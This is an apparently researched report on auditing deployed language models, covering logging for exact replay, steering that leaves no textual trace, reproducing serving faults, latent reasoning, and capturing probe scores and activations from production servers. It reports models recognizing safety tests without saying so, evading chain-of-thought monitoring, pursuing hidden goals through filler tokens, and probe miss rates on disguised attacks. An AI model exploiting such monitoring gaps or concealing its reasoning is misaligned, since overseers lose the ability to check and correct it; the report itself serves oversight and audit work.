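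Long runs create another version of this problem because the software that manages them often drops or summarises older material to fit the model's input limit. If the auditor replays the full log, the model processes text that was no longer in its input when it acted. The replay might contain a clear trace of a warning that the software had removed hours earlier, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent still had access to it. To avoid this, the operator needs to record where the software cut or rewrote the input, and the auditor has to replay each version of the input separately.

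### Recording which model ran

A company can update a model's weights without changing its public name, but a hash of the weight files identifies which version ran. The hash should cover the files the server loaded, because many services run a compressed copy that uses fewer bits per weight, and its activations differ from those of the full version.

The operator may also have changed the model without touching these files. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a server loads for a particular customer or task. A steering vector is a fixed vector that the server adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. If the operator steered the model away from a topic and didn't record it, the replay recovers the activations of the unsteered model. An auditor might then find a strong representation of the topic that was weak or absent in the original run. The record needs a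 hash of each adapter and vector, and the layer, strength and tokens at which the server applied it.

The auditor can check for large mistakes in the input or the weights with little extra computation, because a replay also produces the logits, which show how probable each recorded token was. If the model gave an odd answer because of an instruction in a missing system prompt, that answer will be very unlikely in the replay. This check could still miss a slightly different version of the weights. To detect that, the auditor needs the seed or a fingerprint of the original activations.

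### Recording how the computation ran

The wrong number format can ruin a replay. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, the model's activations exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504, and 80% of the stored vectors contained no usable numbers. That failure is easy to notice, but replaying an fp16 run in bf16 would raise no error and would add unnecessary drift. The KV cache can have its own format, so the record should include that too.

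Cankaya lists five things the operator has to record for an exact match: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across GPUs, the software versions including any custom kernels, and the batch size at every forward pass. Most stay the same for weeks. The batch size changes constantly, but it is only one whole number per pass. If the server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, as vLLM can, the operator also has to record the length and phase of each request in the batch. Without these details, the auditor can still replay the run if some drift is acceptable. Software versions deserve the most care, given the 1–5% difference between two versions of CUDA.

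Prompt caching makes a run harder to reproduce exactly, because the keys and values for the cached part come from an earlier request, in another batch and perhaps on another machine. A replay recomputes that part, and if the weights were the same, the results differ only by rounding. But if a fault let the server reuse a cache from before a model update, the original run combined numbers from two versions of the model, and no ordinary replay of either version would reproduce it. An auditor could rule this out with a record of which tokens came from the cache and which version of the model filled it.

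For mixture-of-experts models, the operator can record which experts processed each token. In a model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token in each layer, the record is 480 small numbers per token. An auditor can compare this record with the experts chosen in the replay. Where two experts had nearly equal scores and the replay chose a different one, the auditor can make it use the original.

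## Which audit questions cannot be answered if only transcripts are kept?

With the exact tokens, the weights and the execution settings, an auditor can usually recompute a model's activations. Many operators keep only the readable text, which is enough for some questions and useless for others. A question can be answered from a record when the answer is the same for every run that would have left exactly that record.

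An auditor can't determine the temperature from the transcript of the exchange "My favourite colour is green." With the logits used earlier, a random draw of 0.70 gives "green" at T = 1, and a draw of 0.90 gives "green" at T = 0.5, so both runs leave the same text. A log entry with the temperature rules out one of them. Extra records can only rule out more runs, so any question an auditor can answer from the transcript alone can still be answered when the operator keeps more.

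The test is strict, but an auditor will often accept an answer that holds for nearly all compatible runs, or one that relies on a reasonable assumption about how the operator works. The test also assumes that the record is accurate, and verifying that is a separate problem.

The table applies it to ten questions. Each column adds to the one on its left. "Full metadata" means everything an operator should record according to the last section, from the exact tokens and the system prompt to the seed and the batch sizes.

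| Question about the run | Transcript alone | Plus weights and full metadata | Plus monitor outputs | Plus saved activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model write, and which tools did it call? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which model answered? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the prompt contain a hidden instruction? | Only if the transcript includes the whole prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was a steering vector or similar policy active? | No | Yes, if the operator logged it | Yes, if the operator logged it | Often, even if the operator didn't log it |
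| Did a monitor fire, and what was its threshold? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the model represent that it was being tested? | A hint, if it wrote so | Usually, by replay | Usually, by replay | Yes, at the layers saved |
| Did a software or hardware fault produce this token? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | More often, with a rough location |
| What would the model have done with a different input? | No | Yes, by running it again | Yes, by running it again | Yes, by running it again |
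| If the model reasoned in vectors, what were they? | No | Usually, by replay | Usually, by replay | Yes |
| If the weights change during use, which ones processed this run? | No | Only with a copy or a full log of the updates | Only with a copy or a full log of the updates | Only with a copy or a full log of the updates |

An ordinary business may struggle to determine even which model gave an answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage. The bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the mortgage doesn't suit the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of its fine-tuned model was serving that channel at the time, and which prompt template and decoding settings were active. The transcript doesn't contain this information,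 and many companies have it scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

Monitors need their own records because they are separate programs, and replaying the model doesn't show what threshold a monitor used or whether it ran. If the operator has kept a copy of the monitor, an auditor can rerun it on the transcript and get a score of, say, 0.62, which would have raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. The monitor may also have timed out that day, or someone may have switched it off.

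A transcript may not show whether a model recognized that it was being tested, because the model can represent this in its activations without writing it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason, and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But descriptions of its activations, produced with Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, such descriptions indicated recognition of a test more than 5% of the time, while the model's written recognition stayed near zero in most of the 16.

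A transcript of a refusal doesn't show whether the model suspected a test, because a model that took the scenario as real could have written the same refusal. An auditor who also has the weights can answer the question by replaying the transcript and reading the activations, to the extent that the descriptions of those activations are accurate. Written reasoning may become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and more success at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

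### The case for not saving activations

Saved activations change the answer in only a few rows of the table. There is a good argument that most operators can do without them, because keeping everything needed to replay a run in effect preserves the activations and takes far less storage.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists 18 kinds of information that investigators of an incident might need, including prompts, reasoning traces, logs from the surrounding software, seeds, model versions and the state of each tool. The list does not include activations. For serious incidents, the paper proposes that developers give investigators access to the same model version and runtime environment used in the incident, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

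Gaps in the execution settings don't weaken the argument much. Missing batch sizes, for example, cause only a small drift, which rarely changed a probe's verdict in Khatri's tests. An operator with a limited budget should complete its metadata before it saves any activations.

For most runs of an ordinary model, then, the transcript, weights and metadata are enough. They fall short when nobody can carry out the replay, or when two runs could share the same tokens, weights and metadata but differ in their activations in a way that changes the answer. That happens in these situations:

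- The weights or some of the tokens are gone, or the operator has locked the model away, as OpenAI did after the July 2026 incident.
- The operator altered the activations during the run and didn't record how.
- A fault changed the computation and doesn't recur in the replay.
- The answer depends on a difference as small as the numerical drift, and the record lacks the details needed to reproduce the original rounding.
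- The model's state depended on random noise or weight updates that the record leaves out.

None of these cases is common, but an operator may not know at the time that a run is one of them, for example because a fault went unnoticed.

### Steering that leaves no trace in the text

An operator can change what a model writes without changing its weights or its prompt. The operator can add a steering vector to the residual stream or use a logit policy, a rule that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others just before the program picks one. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that someone who sees only a service's outputs can't tell a logit policy from a difference in the weights.

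The proof is short. Let p(w) be the probability that the model gives to token w, and q(w) the probability that the operator would like it to have. The operator adds this amount to the logit of each token:

log( q(w) / p(w) )

When the program converts the new logits into probabilities, the result is exactly q, as long as p(w) is above zero wherever q(w) is. This condition is needed because adding a finite number to a token's logit cannot raise its probability from zero.

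In the colour example, the model gives "blue", "green" and "red" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the operator wants to promote green by changing these to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. It adds −0.80, 0.90 and 0.11 to the model's logits of 2, 1 and 0, which gives 1.20, 1.90 and 0.11. Suppose another company has trained a model that produces these same logits for this prompt, and serves it without any policy. Both services answer "green" 60% of the time, and an auditor cannot distinguish them by their answers to this prompt, however many are sampled.

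An auditor with a reference copy of the first model can detect that something has changed. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Camargo points out that detecting a shift doesn't identify its source. The operator might have served a different checkpoint, trained the model further, added a hidden system prompt, inserted retrieved documents, steered the activations or changed the sampling settings.

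In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. Users could see that something was wrong, but they couldn't identify the cause from the replies alone, because biased training might have produced the same ones. xAI explained that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

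Camargo's paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial ends. Camargo also doesn't claim that steering is undetectable. Open weights, reproducible checkpoints, access to token probabilities or code that auditors can inspect may greatly reduce the problem, and timing measurements or controlled experiments may expose a steering policy.

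The proof is also limited to the next token after one fixed prompt, and it assumes that a second model with the right probabilities exists. To imitate a policy fully, a company would need a second model that matched the steered one on every prompt. An auditor who can test thousands of prompts may therefore find one explanation far more plausible than the other, though the outputs can't prove it.

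Later tests may also miss the policy that affected the run in question. An operator can change a policy from one day to the next without changing the model's name. Camargo also describes a hypothetical policy that pushes harder on users who seem receptive. An auditor who opens a new account three months later might get no steering.

If the operator didn't log the policy, a replay can still show that something is wrong, because the recorded tokens will repeatedly differ from those that the seed and replayed logits predict. Saved activations can then help locate the change. If the saved residual stream after the last layer matches the replay, the operator probably changed the logits or the sampling. If the saved vectors match up to layer 40 but differ from there on, a steering vector at layer 40 is a good guess. A hidden instruction would change the vectors from the first attention step onwards.

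### A fault that engineers could not reproduce

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian because of faulty training examples. In August 2025, a misconfigured server caused earlier Claude models to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. An auditor with only transcripts of the two problems would have little reason to suspect that they had different causes.

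Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. In one, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Transcripts don't show which server handled a request, but a log could record this in a single field.

The remaining fault was in the step that picks the next token, and it was much harder to find. On Google's TPUs, Claude runs across tens of chips or more, so the program has to compare token probabilities stored on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens but may be slightly wrong about the least likely ones on its list.

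In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some operations ran in bf16 and others in 32 bits, and they ranked different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

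Suppose this bug removes "blue" from the list in the colour example. The program then picks "green", and the transcript looks the same as one from a run without the bug, because the model chooses "green" about a quarter of the time anyway.

With the weights and the seed, an auditor can do better. Suppose the seed gives "blue", "green" and "red" the random numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 the totals are 2.5, 1.3 and 0.1, so the program should have picked "blue". The recorded token, "green", scored 1.2 lower. Rounding can swap two tokens that are nearly tied, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

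Karvonen and colleagues average this gap over many tokens and use the result as a score. To test it, they simulated a faulty sampler that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates, regardless of their logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score detected both versions from fairly small samples. For a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, the average score failed to separate the top-2 version from normal variation between GPU types, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps did much better.

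These tests establish whether a service has a fault. It is harder to establish that a fault produced a particular token, because a single token usually provides too little evidence, especially if it was likely anyway.

Running the same software again may not reproduce a fault. Anthropic found that this bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but, after extensive investigation, could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where they removed the change as a precaution. Although they had the weights, code and hardware, they still don't know whether the bug affected Sonnet 4's users, partly because the company's privacy rules limited which conversations they could read.

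Saved values from the original runs would have narrowed the search. With the top-k bug, the saved logits should look normal, with "blue" still ranked first, which would show that the error occurred after the logits were computed. With the misconfigured server, Anthropic says the program sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Saved probabilities would have included those values, and an auditor could have compared them with a replay on a correctly configured server.

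For faults like these, the most useful thing to save is probably the short list of candidate tokens that reached the final sampling step, which takes up far less space than a residual stream. But if debugging tools could make the bug disappear, so might the extra code that copies this list out of the running model.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A complete transcript can still reveal little to a human reader about how the model reached its answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests filler tokens, which are the same for every question and only give the model more room to compute before it answers. With filler tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 could pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. The setting was artificial, and the paper doesn't claim that this would evade a monitor in practice. The filler is uninformative as text, but an auditor can replay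 it like any other tokens to recover the activations.

Some research models reason without producing tokens at all. In a continuous-thought model, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) defines it, the program takes the hidden state at one position and feeds it straight in as the input for the next:

input at position i + 1 = hidden state at position i

After several of these steps, the model returns to ordinary text to write its answer. The transcript contains the question and the answer, with nothing readable in between.

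*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) analyses a design in which the model generates its continuous thoughts deterministically. An auditor with the prompt and the weights can therefore regenerate these vectors if they weren't saved. Each vector is the input for the next, so the auditor has to generate them one at a time rather than in a single prefill pass.

Replaying continuous thoughts is less reliable than replaying text, though. When an ordinary model picks "green", small rounding differences disappear from the next input because the token number is the same either way. A continuous thought carries its rounding differences into the next step, and the auditor has no recorded token to correct them. This may not matter over a short chain, and existing methods typically use only around 10 latent tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*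 (2026). Over thousands of steps, the replay might diverge completely from the original run.

An auditor might not notice that a latent state is damaged. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that such damage isn't directly visible in the state itself and may surface only as a later reasoning error. If a design adds random noise to its vectors, the auditor also needs the seed for that noise.

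Saving the vectors avoids all of this. Ten vectors of 8,000 two-byte numbers take up 160 kilobytes. Researchers have some ways to read them. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work in which probes on a deliberately corrupted model detected misaligned reasoning behind answers that looked fine. It also cites work that partly recovered the intermediate steps of mathematical problems.

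### Loops within a single token

Recurrence in depth, where a model sends a token through some of its layers more than once, sounds similar but is much easier to audit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that repeats its middle two layers, so the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The model has only four layers of weights but does eight layers of processing. It then writes a token as usual, and the next pass starts from that token.

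The recorded tokens still determine the computation, so a replay recovers every loop. The auditor needs to know how many loops the model ran for each token. If the model decides when to stop, a rounding difference could change that number when the decision is close, just as it can change which expert is selected.

This distinction matters for GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that in September 2026 *The Information* quoted an anonymous source saying Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the model's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that it uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave no further detail when Hashim asked. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* later said the change lets models think for longer before each chain-of-thought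 token.

OpenAI has publicly given a rough limit on Astra's depth. The claim that it uses loops comes only from an anonymous report, which the company hasn't denied. Neither account describes Astra as passing vectors from one token to the next instead of text. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers can't yet train a large model to reason that way throughout, partly because models learn to reason from human writing. If these accounts are right, someone with Astra's weights and exact tokens could replay its runs.

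Deeper computation makes the transcript less informative because the model can do more between written tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

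Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and offers a way to measure it. An auditor planning a replay also needs to know whether anything passes from one token to the next that the tokens, the weights and the seed don't determine, and a measure of depth may not show this.

### Weights that change during use

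Replay also assumes the weights stay fixed. Suppose an assistant updates a small adapter after every conversation to suit its users. A hash of the weight files the server loaded on Monday no longer identifies the model that answered on Wednesday, and a replay with Monday's weights would produce plausible activations from the wrong model.

If the weight updates depend only on one customer's conversations, an auditor could start from Monday's weights and repeat each update in order. The auditor would need every conversation used in those updates, the exact update rule and any random numbers it used. Rounding differences would change the weights and affect everything computed afterwards. If the updates combine data from thousands of users, the auditor would need all of their conversations, and the operator may already have deleted some under its own privacy rules.

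It is much simpler to save the adapter before each update, or at least before each run that someone might want to audit. Saved activations are a poor substitute because they would show what the model computed on one input, but an auditor would still need the weights to test what it would have done with another.

An assistant that remembers things by writing notes to a file doesn't have this problem. The notes enter the model as part of its prompt, so an operator that records the exact tokens has already recorded the notes.

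## Which monitor outputs and activations are worth saving, and how are they captured from a running system?

An operator that can replay its runs doesn't need to save every activation, but it still has to decide which ones to copy while the model is running and what to keep from its monitors. A probe score takes the least compute and storage of any internal record, because it is a single number calculated from an activation the model already computes.

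### What a probe score leaves out

For an activation vector h, a linear probe's score is:

score = w·h + b

Suppose the vector has only three numbers, and the probe has w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −1. The activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2) then all get a score of 3. An auditor who has only the score can't tell which of them the model computed.

The residual vector in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, and a probe's score gives the vector's component along one direction, leaving the other 8,191 unknown. An auditor couldn't later use the score from a deception probe to tell whether the model suspected a test. Saving scores from 20 probes would help only a little, because the auditor could calculate a new probe's exact score only if its weights were a weighted sum of the weights of those 20. With the full vector, the auditor could run any probe for that layer.

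On the other hand, a score takes up about four bytes and the vector 16 kilobytes, so an operator can afford to save a score for every token. Many monitors combine the token scores into a running average as the text grows:

mₜ = α × sₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and α sets how quickly the average responds to new scores. With α = 0.5, the scores 0, 0, 8, 0 give averages of 0, 0, 4 and 2. If the operator saves only the highest average, the auditor knows that the average reached 4 but not at which token. If the operator saves all four, the auditor can solve the formula for each sₜ and find the 8 at the third token.

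The operator should save the raw score as well as any probability the monitor calculates from it as 1/(1 + e^−score). In bf16, the probability rounds to exactly 1 for every score above about 6.2, so it can't distinguish a score of 7 from a score of 12.

### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's early defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) used separate language models to check the text. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

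*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system whose first check is a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a probe takes little computation. By the paper's calculation, an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

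When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tried this on production traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where results normally don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a classifier on every exchange. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability.

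Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. These probes read one layer from the middle of the model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks the same prompts. The table compares three monitors: the simplest probe, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to look for attacks.

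| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
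| Missed attacks disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. If only 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the attack, averaging dilutes their scores by a factor of 9,000. The selected probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest, which almost solves this problem, but it still misses more than 40% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest, less than 10% of prompts, to Gemini. The margins of uncertainty were wide.

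Probes that detect an agent's mistakes currently seem to be less accurate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests probes that detect errors in tool calls. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the errors, they also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion. If 1% of calls contained an error, then out of 10,000 calls to a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe would flag 90 bad calls and 3,366 good ones, so under 3% of the flagged calls would contain an error.

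### What to store with a score

A monitor's threshold depends on how its developers weigh missed attacks against false alarms. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Under an earlier weighting that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, it missed 16.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.21% of ordinary coding requests.

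An operator should therefore store the following with each score:

- The probe version, identified by a hash of its weights. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points, and the results varied considerably, so the name of the design isn't enough.
- The model version and the layer or layers that the probe read.
- The token position, and the rule for combining scores if the number covers more than one token.
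- The threshold in force at that moment, and the data used to choose it.
- The action that followed, such as a refusal, a check by a second monitor or nothing.

If a monitor has two stages, the log should keep both scores, because they can't be recovered from the final score. In Anthropic's system, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a final score of 0.65, but so do many other pairs. For the 94.5% of traffic that never reached the classifier, the log should record that the classifier didn't run, because a zero would look like a real score.

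The data used to set the threshold matter because a probe can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack tool-using agents. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a preset threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7–20.0% on the test data. Gao counts the evidence as insufficient because the test had fewer bad cases than the minimum of 40 set beforehand. A second test had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even if none of 23 cases raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level.

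Gao also recommends specifying the unit that an error rate refers to. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 100-step run would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the steps were independent. An auditor who finds one alarm in a long run therefore needs to know how many times the monitor could have raised one.

A monitor's score is sometimes kept longer than the text it scored. Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for its Slack app says that if its classifiers flag a prompt as violating the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. In July 2024, Anthropic was keeping such scores for seven years for all its products. Once the text is deleted, an auditor can interpret the score only from the details stored with it.

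### Copying activations from a busy server

The most direct way to save an activation is with a hook that copies it to disk. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a short program that does this for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM. The program requires turning off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server can launch all at once. Without them, the server must launch each operation separately, which is particularly slow during decode.

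*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents IBM's open-source plug-in, which saves the internal states that an operator lists in a configuration file. When Yu and colleagues tested vLLM Hook at one request per second, the first token took 152–252 milliseconds to appear, compared with 12–34 without the plug-in, and later tokens took five to eight times as long as usual. Each hook paused the model while the data moved from GPU to CPU memory. Yu and colleagues cite a paper on version 0, so version 1 may be faster.

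DMI-Lib, the system that Yu and colleagues built, avoids most of this waiting. The operator adds hook points to the model's code with two lines each. During a run, a saved activation then goes through these steps:

1. The hook point starts a small GPU program that copies the activation into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. The model continues immediately.
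2. The GPU program writes a short note in a second ring buffer, which the CPU can check cheaply. The note gives the location and length of the copy and marks it as ready.
3. A CPU thread collects the notes and moves the data out of GPU memory in batches while the model works on later tokens.
4. Other threads match the data with the request and token they belong to and write them to a database.

These steps work with CUDA graphs because the copying is a GPU operation that the server can record along with the others. In one decode test, removing the GPU buffers raised the overhead from 5% to 64%.

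Yu and colleagues ran DMI-Lib on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It added 0.4–6.8% to the running time when the server processed a fixed set of prompts offline. PyTorch's ordinary hooks added 34–60% with the same custom hook points, and NNsight, a research tool presented in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025), added 54–71%. When requests arrived over time at moderate load, DMI-Lib's average overhead was about 6% while saving the hidden states of every layer. The main offline tests kept the database in memory. Writing it to disk made one test 4.9% slower than running DMI-Lib with no database, so keeping a permanent record would add slightly more overhead than the main offline results show.

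The connection between the GPU and the CPU limits how much DMI-Lib can save. If the model produces data faster than the connection can carry it, the buffer fills up, and a larger buffer only delays this. The operator can choose a completeness policy, which makes the model wait until there is room, so the record has no gaps but users wait longer. Under the alternative, a best-effort policy, the model continues and DMI-Lib stops recording some requests. It can stop recording the newest requests in the batch first, since older ones are likely to finish sooner, or give priority to requests that match a pattern the operator chooses.

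In an extreme test with 325 hooks, waiting made processing several times slower, with an overhead of 692% in one configuration. Dropping some requests reduced this to 56%. Choosing fewer hooks from the start lowers the overhead further. In one comparison of different sets of hooks, it stayed between 0.4% and 17%.

The 325 hooks included attention patterns, which fast attention code never writes out, so Yu and colleagues had to switch to slower code. The patterns are also very large, with about 224 million attention weights for a 1,000-token text in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers of 16 attention heads. It makes more sense for an auditor to recompute them in a replay for the few runs where they matter.

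For routine saving, the residual stream is a better choice than the queries and keys, because hooks on the queries and keys can slightly change the output. An operator who turned those hooks on only for suspicious runs would change the computation in the runs an auditor is most likely to examine.

### Matching each vector to its token

A server that combines requests also combines their activations. Suppose a batch contains four tokens from Ann's request, three from Ben's and five from Carla's. At each layer, the server produces a table of 12 rows, with no labels showing which request each row came from. If the program that saves the table is off by one row, it files Ben's first vector under Ann's request. The vector itself would not reveal the mistake, and the auditor could attribute a sign of deception to the wrong conversation.

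To collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking with SGLang, Goodfire had to match each row of activations to its token's position in the prompt. SGLang splits long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate passes, so the program needs each chunk's starting position to work this out. If the chunks are 4,096 tokens long, for example, row 100 of the third chunk belongs to position 8,292 of the prompt. Some of SGLang's fields made the matching harder because they have different meanings in prefill and decode.

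Goodfire's program attaches a small record to each saved tensor while the model is running. Later, on the CPU, it splits the tensor by request and labels each piece with its sequence, chunk and token positions. The model was spread over eight GPUs, and at some points in a layer each GPU held only part of the result. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the vector from pieces.

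Goodfire's pipeline processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. With ten such machines, it could collect activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, whereas a simpler approach would have taken closer to a week. Goodfire was processing existing text, so it needed only prefill and gave up CUDA graphs. An operator can use these figures to estimate how fast it could replay many old transcripts, but they are little help in estimating the overhead of saving activations while a model answers users.

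vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, makes it possible to save activations for selected requests. A caller adds a setting to a request, and the plug-in uses vLLM's list of request boundaries to copy only the rows that belong to it. Other requests in the same batch can run without any saving, or with steering. This could suit an operator that wants to record its riskier agents without slowing down every customer.

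The plug-in also works with very large models spread over several machines. Its developers used it to test three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and processed 371 examples in under four and a half minutes. In their own benchmark on a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer for every token made vLLM about 20% slower. That slowdown is much larger than DMI-Lib's, but the tests used different models and hardware. vLLM-Lens currently supports only the residual stream.

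With any of these tools, an operator can check that vectors are matched to the right tokens by saving the token number with each vector and replaying a few runs. A vector filed under the wrong token will usually differ from the replayed one by far more than numerical drift would cause.

### Choosing what to save

An agent based on a model with 80 layers might process 10,000 tokens in a run and make 20 tool calls. Saving every layer's activations for every token would produce 800,000 vectors. The table compares four ways to save fewer, using the 5.5% from Anthropic's probe only as an illustration.

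| What the operator saves | Average vectors per run | What an auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, for every token | 10,000 | Anything visible only at earlier layers, or at later ones if the weights are gone |
| Every layer, at three points around each tool call | 4,800 | Anything that happens between those points, and answers given without a tool |
| Every layer and token, in a random 1% of runs | 8,000 | Almost any particular run |
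| Every layer and token, in the 5.5% of runs that a monitor flags | 44,000 | Whatever the monitor misses |

An operator that saves one layer for every token doesn't have to guess which moments will matter, but it must choose which layer to save. That choice will often depend on the available tools. Sinha saved layer 20 of a 28-layer Qwen model because the natural language autoencoder released for that model uses layer 20. A single layer would not be enough to recalculate the score of Anthropic's probe, which uses every layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes performed worse as they used fewer layers.

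An auditor who still has the weights can use a saved layer to recompute all the later ones, though. For example, the vectors of all tokens at layer 20 determine everything the model computes after that layer, so the auditor can feed them into layer 21 and run the rest of the model. This works only if the operator saved the vectors for every token, because attention at layer 21 also uses those of earlier tokens.

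With tool calls, the operator chooses the moments instead. Sinha captured activations after the agent had read untrusted content, just before it chose a tool and just before the tool ran. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies when reasoning models decide to use a tool, using activations from just before the reasoning starts, at its first token, at several points up to three-quarters of the way through, and at its end. Both sets are reasonable, but the decision may come earlier than expected. In Sinha's tests, a probe trained to predict unsafe calls could do so two steps ahead, and the runs were too short to test earlier steps. An operator that saves activations only at the call would not have the activations from those two steps.

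The rigged tool from Anthropic's tests is a harder case for this approach, because the signs of deception appeared only at the answer, after the tool call. An operator could add final answers to its list but can't list every kind of decision in advance.

The server also can't detect a tool call until the model writes its first token. To save the activations computed just before that choice, the server has to hold recent activations for a short time and discard them if no call follows.

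Random sampling is the simplest of the four policies and the only one that gives a fair picture of what the model usually does. The operator should sample whole runs, because scattered tokens from many runs can't show how a decision developed. If a customer complains about a specific run, there is a 99% chance that a 1% sample doesn't include it. The sample can also miss rare behaviour. If something happens in 100 out of a million runs, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them.

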